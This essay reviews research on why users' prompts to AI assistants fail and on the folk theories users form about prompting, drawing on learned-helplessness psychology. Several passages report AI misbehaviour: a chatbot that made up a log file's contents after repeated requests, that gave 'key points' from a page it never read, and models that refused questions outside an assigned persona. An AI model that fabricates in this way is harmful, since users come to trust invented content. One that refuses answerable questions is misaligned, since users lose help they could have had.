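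The evidence about content is weaker than the evidence about vocabulary. The researchers changed the vocabulary themselves, but the students chose which clues to include, so those who included every clue may also have written better prompts in other ways. Swapping single terms also doesn't show the effect of reorganising a muddled paragraph. Complete prompts still failed 14% of the time. In one case, the model confused "planet" in the ordinary sense with a variable called "planets".

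Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found that models newer than Codex and Llama 3.1 still fill in missing facts only some of the time. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, to write programs that predict risk from past records. One program was to help a child-welfare agency decide which reports to investigate, so it had to estimate the risk to a child if the agency did nothing. But the records included children whom the agency had helped. A program that learns from all of them may rate a child as low-risk because similar children did well *after* getting help. One remedy is to learn only from cases in which the agency did not step in.

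In the child-welfare task, the six earlier models never solved this problem when the prompt did not mention it, and the five newer ones solved it 23% of the time. When the prompt included a fairly simple description of the intervention and of how the agency would use the predictions, nearly every response from the newer models solved it, while the earlier models' results were mixed. When the prompt also specified the method and the assumption behind it, 99 to 100% of the programs were right.

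It is hard to say whether the prompt or the model caused the failures. In the bare child-welfare prompt, the analyst left out the important point that past decisions had affected the outcomes. In 57% of the newer models' responses to that prompt, the explanation mentioned this effect but the code did not account for it.

### Identical prompts, different answers

Even a complete and well-phrased prompt can fail on one run and succeed on the next. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 very hard science questions, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts and the randomness setting at zero. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate was about 18 percentage points lower when passing a question required 100 right answers out of 100 than when it required 51. So on roughly 35 of the questions,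 the model answered the same prompt correctly on most runs but not all.

The team also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The choice made almost no difference over the whole set of questions. On single questions, it sometimes made a difference of up to 61 points in favour of "please" or 63 points in favour of the order, for reasons the researchers could not identify. A user could therefore see a real and repeatable improvement from a change of tone on one question and still be wrong to expect it on the next.

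An instruction about how to format the answer had a more consistent effect. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 points, and the share for GPT-4o-mini fell by 12.1. But the share that each model got right at least 51 times showed no reliable change. The instruction seems to have made answers more consistent without helping the models solve more questions. Someone who asks each question once would struggle to notice that benefit.

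Newer models also vary between runs, and how much they vary depends heavily on the task. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five runs of the same multiple-choice test gave total scores within 1.6 percentage points of each other for every model and prompt. Similar totals can hide variation, because a model can miss different questions in different runs. A model can also get a stable score while making the same mistakes every time.

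Answers to open-ended requests vary far more. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer-support records and asked for things like the top three complaints. They scored each pair of answers from 0 (all themes matched) to 1 (none did). The average was 0.765, which means that two lists of five themes would share only about one. They tried three sets of instructions, including one that asked for consistent categories, and this average comes from the most stable set that reliably produced usable output.

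Bagal and colleagues were comparing ordinary models with their own, more stable product. They matched themes by how similar the names were, so they may sometimes have counted two names for the same complaint as different themes. They also measured only consistency, and several different lists could be reasonable summaries of the same records. Still, a user who rewords such a request and gets a very different list has learned almost nothing about the new wording.

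### Requests spread over several messages

Users often respond to a bad answer by adding a correction in the same chat. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a request arrives in pieces like this. They split 600 complete requests into short parts and had a language model play a user who revealed at most one part per message. In one example, the simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

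The 15 models did 39% worse on average when they got a request in parts over several messages than when they got the original all at once. Splitting the requests could have garbled them, so the researchers also listed all the parts in a single message. Performance was then 95% of the original level, so the models could evidently cope with the new phrasing and did badly because the facts arrived one at a time.

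Splitting the request mostly hurt reliability. For each request, the researchers compared a very good run (the 90th percentile) with a very bad one (the 10th). Splitting lowered the scores of the good runs by 16% and more than doubled the gap between good and bad. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then build on it when the real details arrived.

On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93 out of 100 when it got the full request at the start and 59 when it got the request in pieces. Restating every part in a final message in the same chat raised the lower average to only 77. A user can therefore write a complete prompt and still get a worse answer because of what is already in the chat. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that even their best wording was not good enough.

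The simulated users were unusually cooperative, since they always supplied every fact and never changed their minds, but they also gave those facts in an unusually piecemeal way. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and caution against reading it as a measurement of natural conversation. The loss also does not occur in every task. In a smaller test with two models, translating a document a few sentences at a time went about as well as translating it all at once, probably because later sentences rarely required changes to the translations of earlier ones.

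Models released since then still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same method on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least (0.137), Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 despite scoring highest on complete requests, and the small Qwen3-14B lost the most (0.224). According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), letting the model look up documents does not solve the problem, partly because splitting a question into pieces changes which documents the search finds.

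*ToolTurns* (2026) gives a less clear result for agents. Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but some of the drop may be because the automatic judge did not have the evidence the agent had gathered earlier in the conversation.

Researchers disagree about what to blame. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but that communication between user and model breaks down. That would make the failure partly the user's, although a chat product invites people to explain themselves gradually.

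Li and colleagues tested how an assistant's own earlier replies affect its last answer. They took finished conversations, kept every user message, replaced the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance, and the average gain over all tasks was small (0.027). But the user's messages were identical in both versions, so their phrasing cannot explain the difference.

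Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new chat and put everything into one message, if necessary after asking the assistant to collect the requirements. This is sensible advice for getting a better answer, but it is less useful for finding out what went wrong, because the new chat changes three things at once. It removes the old replies, brings the facts together, and produces a new answer that could differ by chance alone.

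### A diagnosis by repeated runs

To find the cause, a user has to change one thing at a time and run each version repeatedly. Suppose the manager needs the last day on which she can cancel a contract that requires 30 working days' notice. Her prompt doesn't say that her firm is in Scotland, where some public holidays differ from those in England, so the assistant would have to infer the location from an address in the contract. Her lawyer has already told her the right date, so she can check each answer. She runs four versions 20 times each, always in a new chat, and alternates between them so that a change in the product would affect them all. The results below are invented.

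| Version | Correct answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6 |
| Same facts, reworded | 7 |
| Original prompt plus "We are in Scotland" | 15 |
| Original prompt on a stronger model | 16 |

Rewording raised the success rate from 30% to 35%, a difference of one run, which chance could easily produce. With so few runs, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 34, so they don't prove that wording is irrelevant. But they give her no reason to think her phrasing was the problem.

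Adding the missing fact raised the rate to 75%. If the fact made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one such comparison in 100, so leaving it out was almost certainly a cause of the failures. The stronger model reached 80% with her original prompt. It could usually find and use the clue in the contract, so the first model's limits were also a cause. Chance mattered too, since the original prompt sometimes worked unchanged.

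One retry would have shown her very little of this. As with the missing termination dates, a better second answer could easily be luck, since at the rates in the table a retry succeeds 35% of the time with the new wording and 30% with the old. A single retry can also hide a real improvement, because adding the fact still fails one time in four. A user whose only attempt failed might drop the change that would have helped most.

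The manager might now want to know what share of the failure was her fault. The original prompt failed 70% of the time. Adding the missing fact alone cut the failure rate by 45 points, and changing the model alone cut it by 50. These gains add up to 95 points, more than the original 70, because they overlap. The stronger model can often work out the fact she left out.

A fifth invented result shows why the prompt's share of the failure has no single value. Suppose that the stronger model, given the missing fact, succeeds 19 times out of 20. The two changes together then raise the success rate by 65 percentage points. The fact adds 45 of those points (69%) if she supplies it first, but only 15 (23%) if she changes the model first. She could average the two orders to get 46%, but averaging is just one convention for dividing credit, and another would give a different number.

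The finding that prompts account for half the gain in the image experiment also depends on the order in which the model and the prompts are changed. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first and then the prompts. They also ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, where those prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the DALL-E 2 users' own, a difference that could easily be chance. If the prompts are changed first, they account for about 12% of the gain and the model for 88%. The longer, more detailed prompts were worth writing only for a model that could use the detail.

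The manager has good reason to change the prompt first, even though it was only one of the causes, because mentioning Scotland takes a few words and a stronger model may cost money.

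## What users believe about prompts and how those beliefs hold up

Hardly anyone will send a prompt 80 times, as the manager did, to find out what is wrong with it. Most people rely on what they already believe about the assistant. Someone who thinks of it as a search engine will try different keywords, and someone who thinks it isn't trying hard enough may threaten it. Researchers call these informal beliefs folk theories, a term borrowed from cognitive science. Much of what they know about folk theories of software comes from studies of social media feeds.

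### Facebook's hidden filter

In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know an algorithm chooses which of their friends' posts they see. These 25 believed that every post appeared in their feed, so when Facebook hid one, they thought they had missed it by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Participants also often took a missing post to mean that a friend had chosen to leave them out.

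Of the 15 who did know, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Feed users can make that comparison every day, but users of a chat assistant have very little to compare.

People who know that an algorithm exists still have to guess how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* reports ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who believed Facebook favoured posts with commercial words, so they added product names to their own posts to get them seen. Users who add "I'll tip you $1,000" to a prompt are using much the same tactic.

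A folk theory is looser than a mental model, which is a user's working picture of how a system produces its results. "Hashtags get you noticed" is a folk theory even if the person who believes it has no idea why it would be true. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 young people for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, and one student held roughly this theory about Instagram. The student had noticed that search results seemed to depend on hashtags, started using them, and got more attention from the intended audience. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" because it serves the person's purpose whether or not it is correct.

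Nearly all the participants drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or read elsewhere. Most changed their theories readily when the interviewers suggested new factors. The eight who held on to theirs tended to rely on their own observations. If users of assistants are similar, the prompting beliefs hardest to change will be the ones people think they have seen work.

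### The search-engine picture

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites studies in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one. A search engine finds existing pages, while a language model composes new text using patterns stored in its weights (the numbers set by training) and whatever is in the current conversation. Many assistants can also search the web before they answer, so a user may not know whether an answer drew on a search.

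Thinking of an assistant as a search engine encourages users to reword prompts that fail. When a search finds nothing useful, people usually try different keywords, since repeating the same query would do little good. An assistant may well succeed on a second attempt at the same prompt, but a user who expects the same result has no reason to try again.

Some users wrongly think that an assistant remembers everything they have told it, and others that it remembers nothing. Lin explains that a model's weights do not change during a chat, that the model can use only a limited amount of the current conversation, and that the company may keep a separate store of notes from earlier chats. Whether a correction from last week still has any effect depends on that store, which differs between products. A user who wrongly thinks the assistant has "learned" the correction will leave it out of the next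 prompt.

Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* also reasoned about the model as if it had a mind, even though they recognised that it was a statistical system. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term use, argues that conversation in ordinary language encourages this, and that users then keep their beliefs about the system despite evidence that should make them reconsider its reliability.

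### Requests that no rewording could rescue

Some beliefs lead people to keep asking for something the assistant cannot do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in the logs of a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could only exchange text and could not open web pages, run programs, make images or remember earlier conversations.

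The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations about Python programming for requests that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. They then read the 754 most likely matches themselves and found such requests in 450. The most common mistake, in 221 conversations, was expecting the chatbot to read a web page or other online material. Users treated it as a calculator in 85 conversations, asked it to run code in 84, and wanted an image or other non-text output in 62. Only eight users expected it to remember an earlier conversation. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and the screening missed an unknown number of cases, so the figures don't show how common these beliefs are.

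The chatbot often failed to correct users. It explicitly said it could not do something in just 31% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 63% for images and similar requests but 25% for web pages, probably because a text-only model can easily produce a plausible answer about a page it has not read. One user linked to software documentation and received "key points" that described a different method from the one on the page.

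These replies may have helped the belief persist. Of the internet addresses (a rough stand-in for users) that sent requests to use online material, 18% did so in more than one conversation. None of the 62 that sent requests for images or other non-text output did so twice. People may have learned from failures they could see, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that they may instead have stopped using the chatbot, and the logs don't show which happened.

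Repeating a request could even seem to work. One user repeatedly asked for the contents of a log file whose name was only a placeholder in the model's example. The model first explained that it had no such file, but after further requests it made up the contents. Anyone who believed they were real would have concluded that repeating a request gets past a refusal.

Many assistants can now do most of what this chatbot could not, so the same expectations are often correct. Whether they are correct still depends on the product, the subscription and the settings, so a belief formed while using one assistant can be wrong about another. For example, OpenAI's tool for running code was at first an option for paying users and later became a default.

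Users may also be rewording prompts when the obstacle is an instruction they can't see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) studied system prompts, a company's hidden instructions to the model, which take priority over what the user types. In one example, a system prompt forbids copyrighted material and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach. The model should refuse, however politely the user rewords the request. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted to know about system prompts and to have some control over them, though how much control they wanted depended on what the instruction governed. The paper also warns that users may mistake the effects of a system prompt for traits of the model. They might then switch to another product that uses the same model, or spend an hour looking for wording that suits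 the model's supposed character.

The table lists beliefs that could lead to useless rewording, with the remedy in each case.

| What the user wrongly believes | What the user may try | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has opened the link | "Read the page properly this time" | Pasting in the text |
| The assistant has run the code | "Make sure it really works" | Running the code and reporting the error |
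| The assistant remembers last week's chat | Reminding it more firmly | Supplying the old material again |
| Nothing but the wording stands in the way of the request | Softer or more precise wording | A product with different instructions |
| The assistant could do better if it tried | Praise, threats or money | A missing fact, a stronger model or another run |

The last belief underlies several of the best-known prompting rules, and researchers have tested these on thousands of questions.

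### Politeness and rudeness

The oldest of these rules is to say "please". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew some attention to it by saying that users' courtesies cost the company tens of millions of dollars, which he called "money well spent". Early evidence also gave the rule some support. In 2024, Yin and colleagues tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese and found that rude ones often did worse, although extreme politeness did not reliably help. But their results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions look more like noise than a trend. Across eight levels of politeness, the best score (79.1%) and the worst (73.9%) came from neighbouring levels in the middle, and the rudest prompt did slightly better than the politest.

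The belief that rudeness works better than politeness gained support from a 2025 paper by Dobariya and Kumar. *Mind Your Tone* tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each asked in five tones. The model scored 80.8% with very polite openings and 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The gap amounts to only two questions out of 50.

Dobariya and Kumar (2026) then ran a second, larger study, *Mind Your Tone*, in which they repeated the original test ten times in each tone. GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones, narrowing the gap from 4 points to 0.4. They also gave four models 570 questions from 57 subjects, again with ten runs per tone, and added flattery and threats as tones. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for five of the seven tones.

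| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

No tone was best for every model. Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest score and GPT-5-nano its lowest. Tone hardly affected the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the other two models lost about 10 points or more at one extreme of tone or the other. Dobariya and Kumar speculate that a prompt's tone may change how much a model reasons before answering. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones, which fits the idea.

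For Gemini 2.5 Flash, threats had a statistically reliable advantage over a neutral tone, but it amounted to only seven or eight questions out of 570. The significance test compared repeated runs on the same questions, so it shows that the advantage recurs on those questions but is much weaker evidence that threats would help with a different set.

Other tests conflict with the finding that rudeness helps, and with one another. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,450 questions from six subjects, with ten runs in each of three tones. Rude prompts reliably worsened answers from GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, but only in some humanities subjects, and had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the effects faded when the researchers pooled the subjects. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) compared five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and found that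 the effect of politeness depended on the language and the model. Llama 3 was the most sensitive, with a range of 11.5%.

Meincke and colleagues at Wharton compared "please" with "I order you" at three pass marks for each of two models, and only one of the six comparisons showed a reliable difference. The share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly on a majority of attempts was 6.6 points higher with "please". One such result in six comparisons is weak support for a general rule.

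A user has no good reason to blame a wrong answer on leaving out "please", but insults and gushing praise seem worth avoiding with some small models.

### Threats and money

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Other users have recommended offering the model a tip. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

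The team compared a plain prompt with eight variations. Some threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy if it got the answer wrong. Others offered $1,000 or a trillion dollars, or said the answer was very important to the user's career. Each model answered the 198 science questions from the team's first report and 100 engineering questions 25 times with every prompt, for a total of about 335,000 answers across all models.

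Threats and tips made no meaningful difference overall. On the science questions, only five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the differences were small. On the engineering questions, ten were significant, nine of them for the two Gemini models. Not all of these were improvements. One prompt was an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly every time. The Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of the question, and their engineering scores dropped sharply.

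The biggest gain came from a prompt that cast Gemini 2.0 Flash as an expert who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment, which raised the model's engineering score by nearly 10 points. The prompt also said that a predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, promised a billion dollars, and asked the model to complete the task fully. Any of these details could have helped, and no other model showed a comparable gain.

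On single questions, the variations raised accuracy by up to 36 points or lowered it by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. So Brin could be accurately reporting what he had seen and still be giving bad advice.

### Expert personas

The most respectable popular rule is to give the model a role, as in "act like a world-class Python developer". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged this in their guidance, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. The magazine describes the fourth report from the Wharton team, which tested six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty, in subjects such as science, engineering and law.

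Expert personas gave no consistent improvement over a prompt without one. Matching the expert to the subject, such as a physics expert for a physics question, made little difference. Asking the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six, which shows that they were following the instruction. Models given a persona from the wrong field sometimes declined to answer because the question was outside their expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. A user who had assigned the role could easily mistake these refusals for a real limit of the model.

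Users who follow this rule have a better reason than those who offer bribes, since the advice came from the companies that make the models. But because the advice is official, they may also draw a worse conclusion when it fails, and suspect that they chose the wrong expert or described it badly.

### Effects that test questions can miss

These experiments mostly measured whether a model picked the right option on a multiple-choice test. Dobariya and Kumar told the models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, as did Cai and colleagues. Such tests can't show whether a polite request gets a friendlier reply, or whether a persona makes a complaint letter sound as if a lawyer wrote it. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the persona study, calls personas "still immensely useful" for shaping a response, but advises against bothering with them for factual work.

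Unlike exam questions, everyday requests also often leave out facts needed to answer them, and a persona can supply some of what is missing. The tests used isolated questions, but in a long chat, a user's insults become part of the conversation the model works from. Newer successors to the models in the politeness and threat experiments may also respond differently.

None of this is evidence that the rules work outside exams. It does mean that users' beliefs about style deserve more trust than their beliefs about accuracy, because they can judge style for themselves. Someone who asks for a warmer email can tell whether they got one by reading it. But the manager looking at a table of seven termination dates can't see that two are missing, so she can't tell whether a threat made the table more accurate.

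### How a useless rule gains believers

A prompting rule can spread even if it has no effect. Suppose that every attempt at a task has a 40% chance of success, whatever the wording. Of 1,000 users, 400 succeed at the first attempt and 600 fail. All 600 then add "I'll tip you $1,000" and try again, and 240 of them succeed. Each of those 240 can truthfully report that the prompt failed without the tip and succeeded with it.

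The other 360 have seen the tip fail, but they have less to report. If one in ten of those who succeeded after offering a tip posts about it online, and one in fifty of those who failed does, there will be 24 posts in favour of tipping and about seven against. The 400 who succeeded on the first try have nothing to report, because they didn't need a trick.

Experience can then strengthen the belief. If the 240 converts include the offer in their next request, 96 of them will succeed again, and 38 of those will succeed the time after that. These 38 have used the rule three times and never seen it fail. According to DeVito and colleagues, people who rely on their own observations tend to hold their theories most firmly.

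Users who add the tip and succeed don't see what would have happened without it. If all 600 had sent their original prompts again, 240 would still have succeeded. If 300 had added the tip and the other 300 had changed nothing, about 120 in each group would have succeeded. The Wharton experiments made this kind of comparison, but individual users almost never do.

This illusion probably makes people overrate rudeness more than politeness. People tend to lose their temper after a bad answer, so an insult often comes just before a retry that had a fair chance of succeeding anyway. A habitually polite user says "please" from the first message, so they can't compare answers before and after adding it.

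Every prompting rule people learn also gives them another way to blame themselves when a prompt fails. They will not blame their tone, for example, unless they have heard that tone matters, and once they know ten rules, they can nearly always find one that the prompt broke.

### How prompts changed between 2023 and 2025

Most ordinary users don't seem to be adding more ritual phrases to their prompts. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests with "please", thanks or similar polite phrases fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

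The share of task requests that did not name the action changed more, rising from 37.1% to 52.0%. A user might write "to English" instead of "translate this to English", or paste in an essay with no instruction. Some of this increase reflects longer conversations, in which "do the same for the rest" is clear. But among opening messages alone, the share rose from about 32% to 45%.

Šekrst and Karlić interpret this as a change in what users think the system can work out. If so, people no longer think of the assistant as a program that needs exact commands, and many are right not to. But a user who relies on the assistant to infer the task may also rely on it to infer a fact it has no way of knowing. Leaving out the word "translate" does no harm when the intention is obvious, but the manager's failure to mention Scotland spoiled many of the answers she got.

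The comparison covers only conversations that people chose to share publicly, and ChatGPT had many more users in 2025, so a different mix of users may explain part of the change. A smaller sample of prompts associated with r/ChatGPT, a forum where people trade prompting advice, showed the opposite trends. Folk rules may therefore influence enthusiasts more than they influence the public.

### The case for the old rules

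Some of these rules may have been useful when people first adopted them. There is some evidence of this for politeness. In Yin and colleagues' study, very rude prompts led to more wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but GPT-4 showed no clear pattern. The evidence for personas is weaker. Meincke says that people "assumed personas would really help" when language models first came out and that it matters less today, but this describes what people assumed rather than a measured benefit. Newer models are not always less sensitive to tone. GPT-5-nano lost 11 points when prompts included a threat, while the older GPT-4o lost two.

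A better defence is that some rules contain good advice in a misleading form. "You are a Scottish employment lawyer" specifies the country and the area of law. "You are a teacher of ten-year-olds" specifies the audience. If these prompts do better than the bare question, the added facts may be the reason, and the user could state them without the role, as in "This is about employment in Scotland." "You are a world-class lawyer" contains no such fact. A persona can therefore be good enough, in DeVito and colleagues' sense, for a reason its user hasn't noticed.

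The rule "give more context" has the same weakness if people take it to mean that any extra text helps. O'Brien and colleagues mention earlier research in which users of program-writing tools believed that giving the tool more information always improved its results. The shutdown email is a counterexample, since it added to the Gemini models' input and distracted them from the question. Extra text helped the beginning programmers when it stated a fact the task depended on, such as the need to round the bill to two decimal places.

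A user can find the useful part of a prompting rule by asking what a competent stranger would learn from the added words. A stranger looking for the last day to cancel a contract would need to know that the firm is in Scotland, but hearing that a puppy's safety depended on the answer would not help them.

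## Whether repeated failure teaches users to give up

Someone who has tried every prompting rule they know and still gets bad answers may stop trying. This is sensible if the assistant can't do the task, but a mistake if they also stop on tasks where a better prompt would work. That mistake is learned helplessness, which people or animals show after learning that their actions don't affect an outcome. The idea comes from experiments on dogs.

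### The dogs that stopped jumping

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) compared three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group received 64 electric shocks in a harness and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group received shocks of the same average length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box with two compartments and a shoulder-high barrier between them. When the lights dimmed, the dog had ten seconds to jump the barrier before a shock came through the floor. Jumping after that ended the shock. Six of the eight dogs whose panel had not worked failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. Only one of the unshocked dogs failed that often, and none of the dogs with a working panel did.

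Both shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, so the difference had to come from whether the dogs could control it. Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did would end a shock, and so had little reason to try in the new box. These dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and escaped, but then went back to enduring the shocks. In a second experiment, dogs that learned to jump the barrier before the inescapable shocks escaped normally afterwards.

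Hiroto (1974) found much the same in students, using loud noise instead of shocks. Students who at first could not stop the noise typically sat and listened to it later, when they could have stopped it by moving a lever. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, also used puzzles, which are closer to a failed prompt. Students who had worked on insoluble problems then did worse on solvable anagrams.

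### Control over an assistant's answers

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, define control by comparing the chance of an outcome if a person acts with the chance if they don't. If the two are equal for everything the person could do, they have no control over the outcome.

In the manager's invented experiment with the cancellation date, she could change the answer little or not at all by rewording her prompt, but a great deal by adding the missing fact about Scotland. A user who only ever changes the wording could wrongly conclude that nothing they type matters.

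A run of bad luck can also lead users to conclude, wrongly, that trying again is useless. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, about 24% of users will fail on all of their first four attempts.

The theory also depends on how much control people believe they have. The users who credited a promised $1,000 tip for a lucky second answer wrongly believed the tip gave them control, so the theory predicts they will keep trying. A useless prompting rule might even protect people from helplessness for a while.

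### How people explain their helplessness

The original theory did not explain why one person gives up on a single task and another on nearly everything. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, proposed that people who find they have no control ask themselves why, and that their answer shapes what happens next. Weiner had already distinguished internal from external causes and stable from unstable ones. The paper added a third distinction, between global causes, which affect many kinds of outcome, and specific causes, which affect few.

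Abramson and colleagues give the example of a student who does badly on the maths half of an exam. If the student blames something global, such as low intelligence or exhaustion, the helplessness should spread to the verbal half, an hour later. If the cause seems stable, the helplessness should return when the student retakes the maths test months later. An internal cause should lower the student's self-esteem, but it does not by itself make the helplessness spread further or last longer. They add that internal causes are often stable and global too, which may be why self-blame and giving up seem to go together.

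Here is how the theory would apply to some explanations users might give for a bad answer. "Global" here means across tasks done with AI.

| Explanation | Type of cause | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "I worded this badly" | Internal, unstable, specific | Another try |
| "I am no good with AI" | Internal, stable, global | Giving up on AI for most tasks, with lower self-esteem |
| "This assistant can't read long contracts" | External, stable, specific | Giving up on long contracts only |
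| "AI is useless" | External, stable, global | Giving up on AI for most tasks, with no loss of self-esteem |

Users who think "I am no good with AI" give up as much as users who think "AI is useless." Persuading discouraged users that the product is at fault might therefore make them feel better without getting them to try again. Persuading them that the problem affects only one kind of task or will soon pass would help more.

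Abramson and colleagues classify a cause as internal or external by how people compare themselves with relevant others. A student who thinks nobody could have solved the problem is universally helpless, while one who thinks classmates could have solved it is personally helpless and will think less of themselves. The manager would feel worse about her incomplete list if she believed other managers were getting complete ones.

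Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, argues in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) that people who can't work a badly designed device tend to blame themselves, especially if others seem to manage. They keep quiet out of embarrassment, so everyone with the same trouble thinks they are alone. Norman once evaluated a computer system in which pressing Return instead of Enter destroyed the last few minutes of work. Users often made this mistake. They had reported other problems but not this one, because they thought it was their own fault.

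A private chat makes this kind of silence even easier. Norman's argument applies well to the PowerPoint user who searched for a menu option that ChatGPT had invented, but less well to a user who left out a fact that no product could have guessed.

### Mixed evidence from people

Experiments on people gave the 1978 theory only partial support. In one that Abramson and colleagues cite, Tennen and Eller gave people a series of unsolvable problems. Those led to think the problems were getting easier did worse on later anagrams, presumably because they blamed their own ability. Those who thought the problems were getting harder did better than usual. AI assistants may seem easy to use because they accept ordinary language, so people may take failure with them as a sign that they lack ability.

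Klein and colleagues (1976), in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, found that depressed participants did much better on anagrams when they attributed an earlier failure to the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. They concluded that failure produces helplessness only when it weakens people's belief in their competence. But Abramson and colleagues emphasise the participants who were not depressed, who did badly after unsolvable problems whichever explanation they accepted. Two further experiments found no helplessness under either explanation, but they are hard to interpret because participants who had no control and received no explanation did not become helpless either.

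In Hiroto's experiment, students who were told that stopping the noise was a matter of chance became more helpless than those who were told it was a matter of skill. Telling users that prompting is a skill may make them feel responsible for failures they didn't cause, but it may also keep them trying.

### The theory in reverse

In 2016, Maier and Seligman argued that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged distress, and that animals learn that they do have control. This reversed their original explanation, that animals become passive because they learn they have no control.

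One reason was that the effect often faded too quickly for a learned belief. Dogs that first entered the box 48 hours after the inescapable shocks, instead of 24, escaped normally. (Five of the six dogs that had already failed in the box did still fail on every trial a week later.)

The main evidence comes from rats. Baratta and colleagues explain that shocks a rat can't stop strongly activate a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. Activating these cells with drugs, without any shock, produces the same passive and fearful behaviour as the shocks. If the rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quietens the cells. The experience of control also changes how the rat's brain responds to later shocks, which protects the rat from becoming passive.

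Most of this research used male rats and electric shocks, and even a string of bad answers is much milder, so we can't use the brain findings to predict how soon a chatbot user will quit. They do suggest shifting the focus from how often users fail, as in the original theory, to whether users have ever seen their own actions make a difference, as in the revised one. A beginner who fixes one bad answer by adding a missing fact might be better prepared for later failures than a beginner whose first ten answers were all good.

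### What discouraged users report

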